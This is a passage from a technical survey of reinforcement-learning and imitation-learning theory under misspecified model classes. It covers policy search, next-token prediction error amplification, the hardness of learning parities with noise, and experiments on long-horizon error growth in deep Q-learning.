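Spanning capacity then understates the difficulty. For every ℓ from 2 to H, there is a class with capacity at most of order H^(4ℓ+2) for which the number of episodes needed grows like 1/δ^ℓ as δ shrinks, until it reaches about 2^(H/3). With ℓ = 10, halving δ multiplies this lower bound by 1,024, whereas with a simulator it multiplies the number of samples needed by 4. The hard environments start each episode in one of 2^(2H) combination locks, so the agent almost never sees the same lock twice and cannot work out its sequence by trial and error.

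A further condition on the class makes online learning possible. Suppose there are K core policies, and each policy in Π has at most D special states, between which it always behaves like one of the core policies. The agent runs the core policies at random and reweights the episodes to evaluate all of Π at once. If some policy reaches one of its special states often, the agent uses that state as a new starting point for exploration. It ignores special states that are hard to reach, since they can add only a small error. The number of episodes is of order

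K² · ( 1/δ² + H · D⁶ · cap(Π)/δ⁴ ) · log(|Π|/p)

For the class with one special state per policy, K = H+1 and D = 1. With 20 steps, a million policies and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 31 billion episodes, ignoring constants, whereas trying every policy separately takes about 1.7 billion. The method saves episodes only when the class is much larger, because the number of episodes it needs grows with the logarithm of the class's size. It is not known whether some condition of this kind is necessary.

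### Good starting states and expert advice

An agent may also be able to start episodes from a distribution μ that covers the important states. In 2003, Bagnell, Kakade, Schneider and Ng proposed Policy Search by Dynamic Programming for this case. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step h, it draws states from μ, tries a random action in each, and follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps, which gives it real returns without bootstrapping. It then picks the policy in Π whose actions at step h gave the highest returns.

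Let e_h be the amount by which the best policy in Π falls short of taking the best action in every state at step h, averaged over μ and given the policies already chosen for later steps. If C is the concentrability of μ, the learned policy's loss compared with the true optimum is at most

C · (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H) + C · H · statistical error

This bound assumes concentrability instead of realizability. Π need not contain an optimal policy, and the bound depends only on the average misfit. With C = 4, H = 10 and every e_h equal to 0.01, the misfit accounts for at most 0.4 of the loss.

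But the designer cannot easily ensure that the e_h are small. They depend on what the algorithm has already learned, so they can be large even if Π contains an optimal policy. If the algorithm has learned an imperfect policy for a later step, the best policy to pair with it at step h may be missing from Π, much as the backup of a wrong value function may be missing from F. Gene Li gives an example with a realizable class in which this problem multiplies a small statistical error by a factor exponential in H.

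Coverage alone is not enough for any algorithm. In another example from the thesis, C is only 6, but without conditions on Π the learner needs exponentially many samples. The distribution μ includes decoy states that the agent never reaches from its real starting point. They look like good states, but their final rewards are reversed. In episodes that start from μ, the decoys' rewards cancel those of the good states, so every fixed sequence of actions earns ½ on average.

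If the learner could also return to individual states, it could tell the decoys apart by trying both final actions from the same state. Gene Li turns this idea into an algorithm for environments with a few hidden states, each with its own set of observations. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in a stricter form of concentrability, which bounds how much more likely a state can be after any single transition than under μ.

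Expert advice seems to help even more. If the learner can ask for the expert's Q-value at any state and action, and the expert's policy belongs to Π, Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe algorithm comes within δ of the expert after about H² · log(|Π|/p)/δ² episodes, with A questions per episode. This number doesn't depend on the spanning capacity. For 20 steps, a million policies and δ = 0.1, it is about 670,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

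If the expert's policy lies outside Π, this advantage can disappear. Gene Li sketches a proof with a binary tree of states. One state near the bottom gives a reward of 1 for the right action. From every other state on that level, the agent moves to a random one of 2^H final states, where an arbitrary table determines which of two actions gives a reward of 1. The expert's policy uses the table, so it can earn 1 from any state higher up. If the learner queries the expert's values for any earlier decision, it finds that both actions are worth 1 under the expert's policy, which doesn't help it choose between them.

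The policies in Π ignore the table and play fixed sequences of actions, one of which finds the special state. The learner must either search for that sequence, which takes a number of queries proportional to cap(Π), or learn the exponentially large table. The expert's advice is therefore not useful here, even though the best policy in Π earns exactly as much as the expert.

### Errors that are large in a few states

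*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) distinguishes global misspecification, the worst-case error over all states, from local misspecification, the average error over the states a policy visits.

Policy-based methods need only the local error to be small, for a reason visible in a standard identity. For any comparison policy, its return minus the return of the learned policy π equals

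Σ over steps of E[ Q^π(x, comparison action) − Q^π(x, π's action) ]

where the states x come from the comparison policy's own path. An error in the estimate of Q^π thus counts in proportion to how often the comparison policy visits the state. Suppose that over 100 steps the estimates are off by 1 in states that make up 0.1% of those visits at each step, and exact elsewhere. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then loses at most 2 · 0.001 · 100 = 0.2. A bound based on the largest error would give 200. Policy-based methods also estimate Q^π from complete returns, so an error in one state does not enter the training targets for others.

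The data must still be informative about the states that the comparison policy visits. For linear features, Agarwal and others (2020) stated this requirement as a bound on transfer error. They assumed that a function fitted to data from a collection of exploratory policies stays accurate on average over the states that any other policy visits. Their algorithm was a policy-gradient method, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its estimated return.

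This kind of robustness took a lot of data because each new policy needs fresh episodes. According to Li and Yang, the best policy-based method needed a number of samples proportional to 1/δ³, compared with 1/δ² for value-based and model-based methods. At δ = 0.01, the policy-based method would need 100 times as many samples, other things being equal.

Li and Yang show that the other two kinds of method can be just as robust. They widen the set of functions that the algorithm considers plausible, so that it includes the best approximation and not only an exact one. They then track the errors along the paths of the policies concerned instead of bounding them everywhere. Over K episodes, the regret is of order

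poly(dH) · ( √K + K · ζ )

where ζ is the local misspecification and d measures the complexity of the class. A variant of the algorithm does not need to know ζ. Bootstrapping therefore does not by itself rule out this kind of robustness.

How much the local measure helps depends on the environment. In a deterministic environment, a policy can reach, with probability 1, a state where the function class is wrong, so the error there counts in full. In Du and colleagues' tree, for instance, predicting 0 everywhere is wrong at every step of the best policy's path.

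### Hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

A designer who cannot describe the whole environment may still be able to describe part of it correctly. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on what the robot did before.

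In their framework, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a convex set M(a) of probability distributions over outcomes. It is true if the actual distribution always lies in that set. Within the set, the environment may choose as it likes, even with hostile intent and in response to past events. The value of a hypothesis is the best reward that an agent can secure against every such choice:

value(M) = max over actions a of min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward under μ

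If M is a true hypothesis in the class, regret over T rounds is T · value(M) minus the reward earned. Realizability then requires only that the class contain at least one true partial description. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares these partial descriptions to classifiers that may answer "don't know".

Suppose that under one hypothesis, action 1 pays at least 0.7 on average and action 2 could pay anything. If the hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret earns at least about 0.7 per round in the long run. Even if action 2 always pays 0.9, the agent may earn only 0.7, unless the class contains another true hypothesis that guarantees more. The agent is therefore assured of roughly the value of the best true hypothesis in the class, which can be lower than the best reward available. A stronger guarantee can be infeasible, because for some problems of this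 kind, regret against the best policy in hindsight must be exponential in the horizon.

To learn which hypotheses hold, the algorithm simulates a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can profit forever, and for N hypotheses the accumulated conflict with a true one is at most of order log N. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. Without that bettor, the market could keep forecasting a reward of 0.9 for an action that yields 0.8, because both values are consistent with the hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7. The agent then chooses actions that either yield enough reward or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

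For T episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where the total reward is in effect at most 1, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of order

√( H² · S³ · A · T )

up to logarithms. Earlier work had a bound that grew like T^(2/3). With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the average shortfall drops below 0.1 after about 20 million episodes, ignoring constants. This bound keeps a separate description for every state, so it does not cover the huge state spaces for which designers need function classes. For single decisions with linearly parametrised hypotheses, the regret also grows like √T, and in proportion to the number of parameters. The general upper and lower bounds do not match, and the algorithm is not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret over several steps.

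## Imitation and next-token prediction with a wrong model class, 2024 to 2026

A program that learns from demonstrations must also do as well as its policy class allows, but it sees only an expert's actions and no rewards. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a small rate of copying mistakes can produce total error that grows quadratically with the horizon. For over a decade, researchers generally thought this growth was unavoidable when learning from recordings alone. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the error can be independent of the horizon if the class contains the expert's policy and training uses the right loss.

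### Judging whole episodes

The older argument starts from the learned policy's mistake rate per step, which is at most of order log|Π|/n when the expert is deterministic and the learner has n recorded episodes and a finite policy class Π. Multiplying this rate by the horizon H and by R, the largest possible total reward, bounds the loss. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound is of order H² · log|Π|/n.

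Both steps are tight, but in different situations. The mistake rate can be as high as log|Π|/n if the policy goes wrong at every step of a few episodes. The factor H is necessary if the policy makes a single mistake in each of many episodes. With deterministic policies, the two worst cases do not occur together. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction q of episodes matches all n recordings with probability at most e^(−nq). With probability 1−p, every policy in Π that matches the recordings therefore disagrees in at most ln(|Π|/p)/n of new episodes. Each such episode costs at most R, so the loss is at most

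R · ln(|Π|/p) / n

For a million policies, H = 100, 10,000 episodes and p = 0.05, the new bound is 0.17 out of a possible 100, while the older argument gives 16.8. The new bound grows linearly with H if every step can earn a reward, as DAgger's bound does at best, and does not depend on H if the total reward is at most 1.

If policies choose actions at random, matching the recordings exactly is no longer a useful test. Foster and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, so training maximises the sum of the log probabilities that the policy gives to the recorded actions. This sum is the logarithm of the product of those probabilities, and the environment's probabilities are the same for every policy. Training therefore picks the policy that makes the whole recorded episodes most probable.

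The natural measure of error is then a distance between distributions over whole episodes. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions P and Q is

D²(P, Q) = Σ over episodes o of ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²

It is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they never produce the same episode. Let r be any measure of quality between 0 and 1, such as whether a written proof is correct. Its averages under P and Q differ by at most ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|. Each term |P − Q| equals |√P − √Q| · (√P + √Q), so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the half-sum by D. A small D therefore keeps the two averages close for every such measure, including those unknown to the learner.

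With probability at least 1−p, log-loss training achieves

D² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/p) / n

The bound contains no H. Its short proof uses the square root of the ratio of a policy's probability for an episode to the expert's. If the policy is at distance D from the expert's, this root averages 1 − D²/2 over the expert's episodes, so its product over n independent episodes averages at most e^(−nD²/2). Training can select this policy over the expert's only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most the product's average. Adding up these probabilities for all policies in Π and setting the total to p gives the bound. With a million policies and p = 0.05, about 336,000 episodes bring D down to 0.01, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

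The number of episodes needed can still grow with the horizon H. If the learner fits a separate policy for every step, log|Π| is a sum of H terms, which a network that uses the same weights at every step avoids. If the expert is stochastic and the total reward can reach H, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of episodes must grow quadratically with H in the worst case, though linear growth is enough when the expert can recover from mistakes. They also prove that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, brings no improvement in general without further assumptions on the policy class.

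In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the learner's normalised shortfall did not grow as the episodes got longer. Their text-generation results were similar but less clear. All of these guarantees assume realizability.

### What the log loss does with a wrong class

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, dropped that assumption. They treat a language model as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The environment only appends that token to the text. Next-token prediction, the standard way to train language models, is then behaviour cloning with the log loss. The class is wrong when a small model has to imitate a larger one it can't match, or when a policy takes only the current state as input but the expert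 also used the past.

Let ε be the Hellinger distance from the true distribution to the best model in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, log-loss training can return a model whose squared distance is of order

min(1, ε²H)

For H = 1,000 and ε² = 0.0001, the best model has D = 0.01, so it loses at most 0.01 on any quality measure between 0 and 1. The trained model's squared distance can be of order 0.1, which makes D about 0.3. At 10,000 tokens the squared distance can be of order 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss in quality.

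A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that for one prompt in 20,000 the correct answer is a row of 1,000 ones. For every other prompt, it is a record of 1,000 fair coin tosses, written as ones and zeros. The class contains two models:

- Model A tosses fair coins, but on the rare prompt it writes a one with probability only ¼ at each token.
- Model B handles the rare prompt perfectly, but its coins come up one with probability 0.505.

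Model A is much closer to the truth, with a squared distance of 0.0001 compared with about 0.025 for Model B. If a good answer has at most 500 ones, the true process gives a good answer to 51% of ordinary prompts and Model B to 39%.

Yet training on unlimited data produces Model B, because its average log loss is lower. On the rare prompt, Model A incurs a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per token, or 1,386 per answer. That averages to 0.069 over all prompts, compared with 0.05 from Model B's slight bias. The log loss for a wrong answer grows with the answer's length, but one wrong answer can lower a bounded quality measure only by a limited amount, however long it is.

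With less data, the outcome depends on luck. About 95% of datasets with 1,000 answers contain no rare prompt, and training on them will almost always choose Model A. In the rest, a single rare prompt is enough to tip the choice to Model B. This is why the general upper bound includes the failure probability. If no model makes a token less probable than the truth does by more than a factor W, the approximation factor for the squared distance is at most of order

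H · log W / p

If the best model gives probability zero to something that does occur, its loss is infinite, training rejects it, and no finite factor holds.

Rohatgi and colleagues fix both weaknesses. The learner removes the 1/p by training separate models on separate parts of the data and using fresh data to choose among them. When a small model copies a large one whose probabilities are available, the learner can mix a little of the large model's probability into the small model's during training. This keeps every loss finite and replaces log W with a logarithm of H and n. The approximation factor is still about H.

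### Three levels of ambition

In principle, a learner can get rid of the factor H as well. The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud, Lucien Birgé and others developed in statistics, compares two models on each whole sequence. If a candidate gives the sequence probability P and a rival gives it Q, the score against the candidate is

( √(Q/P) − 1 ) / ( √(Q/P) + 1 )

This score always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator adds up the scores over the data and returns the model with the best worst-case total against any other model. In the coin example, the rare prompt can contribute at most 1 in favour of Model B, or 0.00005 on average, while the ordinary prompts favour Model A by about 0.0125, so the estimator chooses Model A.

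The estimator's approximation factor is a constant, so the loss of quality stays of order ε however long the sequences are. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid error amplification. But the estimator has to search over pairs of models, and its objective contains a product of H ratios, which makes the estimator impractical for a large model class.

A different loss for each token does not achieve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of token-by-token losses has an approximation factor of at least order H for some class with separate models for each step. This holds even if the learner knows the true distribution, as long as it must fix its model for each step before looking at later ones. The result is limited because the squared misfit in the construction is 2^(−H), about one in a million for 20 tokens, and multiplying that by 20 does no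 noticeable harm. It remains open whether a larger misfit can force the same factor on every token-by-token method. The coin example shows that the log loss fails even at ordinary misfits.

The remaining hope is an efficient algorithm of another kind. Rohatgi and colleagues study this for autoregressive linear models, in which the probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of d given features. The last layer of a language model has this form if everything below it is frozen. When the class is right, log-loss training is efficient and its squared distance is of order d/n, up to logarithms. When the class is wrong and d is at least H, they prove under a cryptographic assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of

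e^( (ln H)^(1−c) )

for any constant c above 0. This expression grows more slowly than any power of H. For H = 1,000 and c = ½ it is about 14. A polynomial-time method with a factor of √H therefore remains possible. The proof also does not cover learners that can see the true probabilities, as a small model can when it copies a large one.

### A secret parity behind the sequence

The assumption concerns learning parities with noise (LPN). The task is to find a secret subset of m bit positions. Each example consists of m random bits and a label for whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even. A quarter of the labels are wrong. Without these errors, each example would give a correct linear equation, and Gaussian elimination on slightly more than m examples would find the subset. With them, adding equations also adds their noise, and the problem seems to become very hard.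 The proof assumes that no algorithm can tell such labels from random ones in time 2^(m^(1−c)), for any constant c above 0.

Rohatgi and colleagues turn this into a sequence problem by using the m bits as the prompt. Each of the H tokens then matches the true parity with a probability that exceeds ½ by roughly 1/√H. A single token gives little evidence of the parity, but a majority vote over several sequences reveals it.

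The features are products of up to t prompt bits, each written as 1 or −1. A polynomial of degree t gives the correct parity whenever the bits in the secret subset sum to between −t and t. This nearly always holds for random bits if t is well above √m. With m = 10,000 and t = 500, the squared misfit is at most 0.000015. So the class contains a very good model, and a learner with a small approximation factor would have to return one that predicts the secret parity, which would break the assumption.

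The best-known attack on LPN, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(Θ(m/log m)), according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026). For large m, the assumption rules out only much faster attacks. The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict the assumption either. Based on the running time given on Computational Complexity, it would be slower than the Blum, Kalai and Wasserman attack even if LPN could be written as a formula with only m variables.

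*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) still described the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN) as a foundational assumption in cryptography. Anthropic published an attack on 30 November, but according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, it is a quantum method against lattice-based encryption, which is a different problem. The assumption therefore still stands, as far as the public record shows. However, Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have made other cryptographic discoveries that they have not published.

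### Buying a smaller factor with computing time

For sequences over two symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm between the two extremes. It cuts the sequence into H/K chunks of K tokens and learns the distribution of each chunk given everything before it. Within a chunk, a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor. The squared errors add up across chunks, so the factor for the whole sequence is of order H/K.

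The running time is polynomial for any fixed K, but it rises steeply. If the features and weights have length at most 1 and the unspecified constant in the exponent is 1, the required number of sequences is about

(2^(K+1) · H/s)^K

where s is the allowed statistical error. With H = 1,000 and s = 0.01, this is 640 billion for K = 2 and about 10⁸³ for K = 10. Halving the factor is already expensive, and reducing it to 100 is out of the question by this method. The idea of predicting in chunks may be more useful than the algorithm. It resembles the way that language models group letters into tokens, and robot policies often output several actions at once.

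### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

A much simpler argument about error growth had circulated since 2023, when Yann LeCun presented a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.7% for 5,000.

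The formula assumes that e is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from an error. Foster and colleagues' theorem shows that, in the realizable case, e need not stay constant as sequences get longer. For a class of a given size, the data limit the error over the whole sequence, so a model trained on longer sequences must make fewer errors per token.

If every model in a misspecified class makes independent errors at the same fixed rate, the best model's distance ε from the target distribution grows with sequence length, and even the ρ-estimator cannot prevent this. Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that a bound in terms of ε is meaningful for pre-training language models, where the misspecification may be large.

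Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accept LeCun's assumptions for the sake of argument and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If e is the error rate per step, the success rate falls to one half at a task length of about 0.69/e steps. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Each halving of the error rate doubles this length, even when the gain in accuracy on a single step looks negligible. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that such growth can continue even as the gains per step shrink.

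### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether the error rate is constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigns numbers to common five-letter words. In each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Even so, the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

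The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Errors in the history led them to make more errors, and increasing model size did not fix this.

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier turns from the input also helped models that did not reason first.

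This experiment tests how a model reacts to its own mistakes, and misspecification plays at most a minor part. The success of the reasoning models suggests that networks of this kind can represent the right behaviour, though reasoning also gives them more computation per answer. GPT-5 had the best single-turn score, adding up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would make about one error in 10,000 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 numbers. DeepSeek-R1 passed 100, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning first, failed at four. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

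### Noise from training

*Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (Block, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes a cause of long-horizon failure unrelated to the function class. Networks usually train on small random batches of data, so each update moves the weights in a slightly random direction. In behaviour cloning, this randomness hardly changed the loss for predicting the expert's next action, but it made the reward over a long episode change sharply from one update to the next.

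Block and colleagues separated the statistical from the computational causes of the swings in performance and traced the swings to the training updates. A tiny change in the policy alters the next state, which alters the next action, and an unstable system amplifies the difference at every step. Many standard remedies did not help, but a running average of the network's recent weights worked surprisingly well. The averaged network belongs to the same class as the original, so the class must already have contained a steadier policy. They found the same effect in language generation, where averaging also helped.

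### Robots that do better without looking

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) comes closer to testing misspecification itself. Its benchmark, OCBench, consists of simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted demonstrations that imitate people's smooth, varied movements. It can generate up to 200,000 steps per second, so a policy can keep training on new demonstrations without running out.

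Even then, policies that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely on two tasks. Policies did far better when they chose 25 actions at once, covering half a second of movement, and carried them all out before observing the state again.

One possible explanation is that choosing actions more often gives a policy more chances to err. Another is that the policy class is wrong. The scripts plan a path and then follow it, so the next action depends on a plan that the current state doesn't fully reveal. A policy that sees only that state cannot represent this behaviour, but a chunk of 25 actions can contain part of the plan.

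Park and Levine tested both explanations:

- They let a policy choose at every step, but from a state between 0 and 9 steps old. It had as many chances to err as the failing policy, yet it performed well, though not as well as the chunks. The number of choices is therefore not the whole explanation.
- They made the scripts draw a new plan at every step, so that the current state was enough to determine the distribution of actions. The gap between single actions and chunks became smaller but did not close. Misspecification thus seems to cause part of the failure, and something else the rest.

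The rest may be due to continuous actions. A learned joint movement never matches the expert's exactly, and in some simple control systems these small differences can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if both policies are simple. *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang et al., 2026) attributes the benefit of chunks to stability, meaning the system damps small deviations instead of amplifying them. This explanation does not require a wrong model class.

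Policies shown the last 24 states fit the demonstrations better but could perform worse, which suggests that missing history was not the only problem. These policies may have learned to repeat their previous action, which is usually a good prediction in smooth demonstrations. They also have more inputs, so they can encounter more combinations that are absent from the demonstrations.

Success on the benchmark kept rising with network size up to about half a billion parameters, roughly a thousand times the size typical for older synthetic tasks. This suggests that smaller classes were too limited. But on one task, policies trained on 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source, and networks four times as large did not remove the difference.

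Park and Levine also rescaled some of the inputs, which leaves the information in them unchanged. With unlimited data, the policies' training and validation losses were almost identical, but their success rates differed widely. The differences became visible when the researchers compared the policies with new scripted plans in the states the policies had reached. Most experiments used only two random seeds, and the demonstrations came from scripts, not people.

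## Error growth measured in deep value learning, 2025 to 2026

Deep value learning, unlike behaviour cloning, trains a neural network by bootstrapping. Since 2025, several groups have measured how the resulting errors grow with task length.

### What a small training loss leaves open

The simplest case is a deterministic chain of H steps whose final value is known, which Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, use for their analysis. Let Q_t be the estimated value of the policy's action at step t, and r_t the reward. The Bellman residual is the amount by which the estimate exceeds its own backup:

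e_t = Q_t − r_t − Q_{t+1}

The true values have a residual of zero at every step. If ε_t is the value error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, it follows that e_t = ε_t − ε_{t+1}. Adding these equations from step t to the end cancels all the errors in between, and the error at the end is zero. This leaves

ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

This is the deterministic form of Jiang and Xie's identity, and it holds for any estimate at any point in training.

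The training loss is the mean squared residual L. If the residuals are random, with mean zero and little correlation, they partly cancel, and the error at the start of a chain of H steps is about √(H·L). If they all have the same sign and size, the error is H·√L, the largest possible for a given L. With H = 1,000 and L = 0.0001, a typical residual is 0.01, and the error at the start is about 0.3 in the random case and 10 in the systematic one, although the training loss is identical. Discounting caps this growth. At γ = 0.995, the error from random residuals levels off at about what 100 undiscounted steps would produce.

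A residual can arise because the function class cannot represent the backup, because the optimiser has not finished fitting it, or because the sample is too small to average out the noise. All three enter the identity in the same way, so growing value errors do not prove that the class is misspecified.

### A thousand times more data

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether more data alone improves offline learning on long tasks. They used four simulated robot tasks. In three, a robot arm either rearranges eight cubes or solves a "Lights Out" puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The agent has to reach any of five goals in each task, and its data come from scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around at random. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion transitions,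 the largest being a thousand times the usual size.

To exclude other difficulties, Park and colleagues gave the agents the exact positions of objects instead of images, and dropped goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They trained the agents with behavioural cloning and three standard offline methods, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC. None of the four ever succeeded with the eight cubes. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time when trained on 1 million transitions and 16% when trained on 1 billion. It usually solved the easiest of the five goals and never solved the others.

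The result stayed the same over a thousandfold increase in data, so a shortage of samples is unlikely to explain it. The same scripts produced adequate data for easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, where the standard methods generally improved with more data. But those versions have fewer objects as well as shorter horizons, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference.

Park and colleagues also tried larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters and eight days of training. These helped somewhat on some tasks but never solved the cube task, and performance sometimes fell as the network grew. Transformers, ensembles of ten Q-functions, different learning rates and several other changes brought no general improvement. Training five times longer helped only in the maze. These results are evidence that the failures don't come simply from a lack of capacity, but a large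 network can still fit some backups badly, and an optimiser can fail to find a good function that the class contains.

### The combination lock

Park and colleagues removed most of these doubts with a smaller test, a "combination lock" with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. Each state has one correct action, which moves the agent forward, and one wrong action, which sends it back to the first state. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. The network receives each state's number as a string of bits, in a scrambled order, so it has to memorise the correct actions.

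One experiment compared ordinary Q-learning with a 64-step version on a combination-lock task. An n-step target adds up n recorded rewards before using a value estimate, so a chain of 4,096 steps needs only 64 backups of 64 steps each. The two learners had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's value errors were much larger and increased with distance from the end of the chain. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little.

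Sampling noise does not contribute to the error, because the environment is deterministic and the data cover every state and action. Misspecification is also an unlikely cause, because the network has about half a million weights, the longest lock has only 8,192 state-action pairs, and the same network learned much better values from 64-step targets.

The difference in success rates is less reliable, because the data made the 64-step learner's choices easier. Half of its recorded stretches consisted entirely of wrong actions, so the target for a wrong action contained 64 penalties instead of one. At the first state, the correct action is better by 64 in these targets, when its true lead is only 1.

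Xu and colleagues corrected this in their own version of the lock, where every action after the first in each recorded stretch is correct. The one-step learner still did much worse. After 1 million updates, its root-mean-square value error was about a thousand times larger with 4,096 states than with 512.

This is far more than the identity predicts for residuals of a fixed size. On a chain eight times as long, random residuals would increase the error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, and systematic ones by a factor of 8. Xu and colleagues mention one systematic cause, a network that pulls all its values slightly towards zero. The residual at each step is then a small fraction κ of the value there, so it increases with distance from the goal. When κH is small, the total error is about κH²/2, but even this grows only 64-fold for the longer chain.

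Unfinished training could account for the rest. Deep Q-learning usually computes its targets with a slowly updated copy of the network. In Park and colleagues' version, the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. Even if the network fitted every target immediately, correct values would need about 200 updates to travel back one state. They would reach the start after about 102,000 updates with 512 states and about 819,000 with 4,096.

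If Xu and colleagues used the same rate here as in their robot experiments, 1 million updates were barely enough for the longest lock. If imperfect fitting halved the speed at which correct values spread, the short lock would still be finished after about 205,000 updates. On the longest lock, correct values would have reached only about 2,500 states after 1 million updates, and the first state's value would still be off by about 1,600. With 64-step targets, the minimum falls to about 13,000 updates, which would explain why that learner showed no such jump.

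Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. It cannot fully explain Park and colleagues' result, because they trained for 5 million updates, about six times the minimum for the longest lock. They also tried slower target updates, but those would lengthen the delay. Faster target updates or longer training would better test whether the delay matters.

### The tabular objection

A tabular method could solve the longest lock exactly in one backward pass over its 8,192 state-action pairs. The length of the lock therefore does not affect how much information the data contain.

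Theory finds nearly the same for random environments. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du proved in 2021 that a tabular agent can achieve a regret of order

√(S·A·K) + S²·A

over K episodes with S states, A actions and a total reward of at most 1. The horizon enters only through a logarithm. Park and colleagues cite this line of work as a sign that deep learning may also be able to escape the cost of a long horizon.

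The two findings concern different errors. In tabular learning, sampling noise at a step matters only if the possible next states differ in value. The variances of these values, summed over an episode, cannot exceed the variance of the total reward, which is at most ¼ if that total lies between 0 and 1. Total noise therefore does not grow with the length of the episode. Residuals from a wrong function class or from unfinished training have no such limit, and they can have the same sign at every step.

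The tabular result also assumes that transition probabilities are the same at every step, so each observation is useful for the whole episode. If they can change from step to step, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to H. Still, the objection shows that long horizons do not inherently require many samples, and that better training methods might avoid much of the error seen in the lock.

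### What shorter horizons gained

Park and colleagues then applied shorter horizons to the robot tasks. One method was SAC+BC with targets of 25 or 50 steps. Another was hierarchical cloning, where one policy proposes a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a second policy chooses the actions to reach it. Hierarchical cloning shortens the policy's task but uses no value function.

SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines the two ideas. A cloned policy proposes 32 subgoals, a value function trained on multi-step returns picks the best one, and a second cloned policy chooses actions to reach it. Double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose among sampled actions. With 100 million transitions, the average success rates over the five goals were as follows:

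| Task | One-step SAC+BC | Multi-step SAC+BC | Hierarchical cloning | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 26% | 36% | 22% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 71% | 6% | 96% | 94% |
| 24-button puzzle | 14% | 21% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 53% | 68% |

The two versions of SAC+BC use networks of the same size, so the large gains on the smaller puzzle and in the maze do not come from a richer function class. But with longer backups, the network has fewer intermediate functions to fit before the final one. If it fits some of those badly, the class is far from Bellman complete, and fewer backups would also help for that reason. The experiment cannot separate this effect from faster optimisation.

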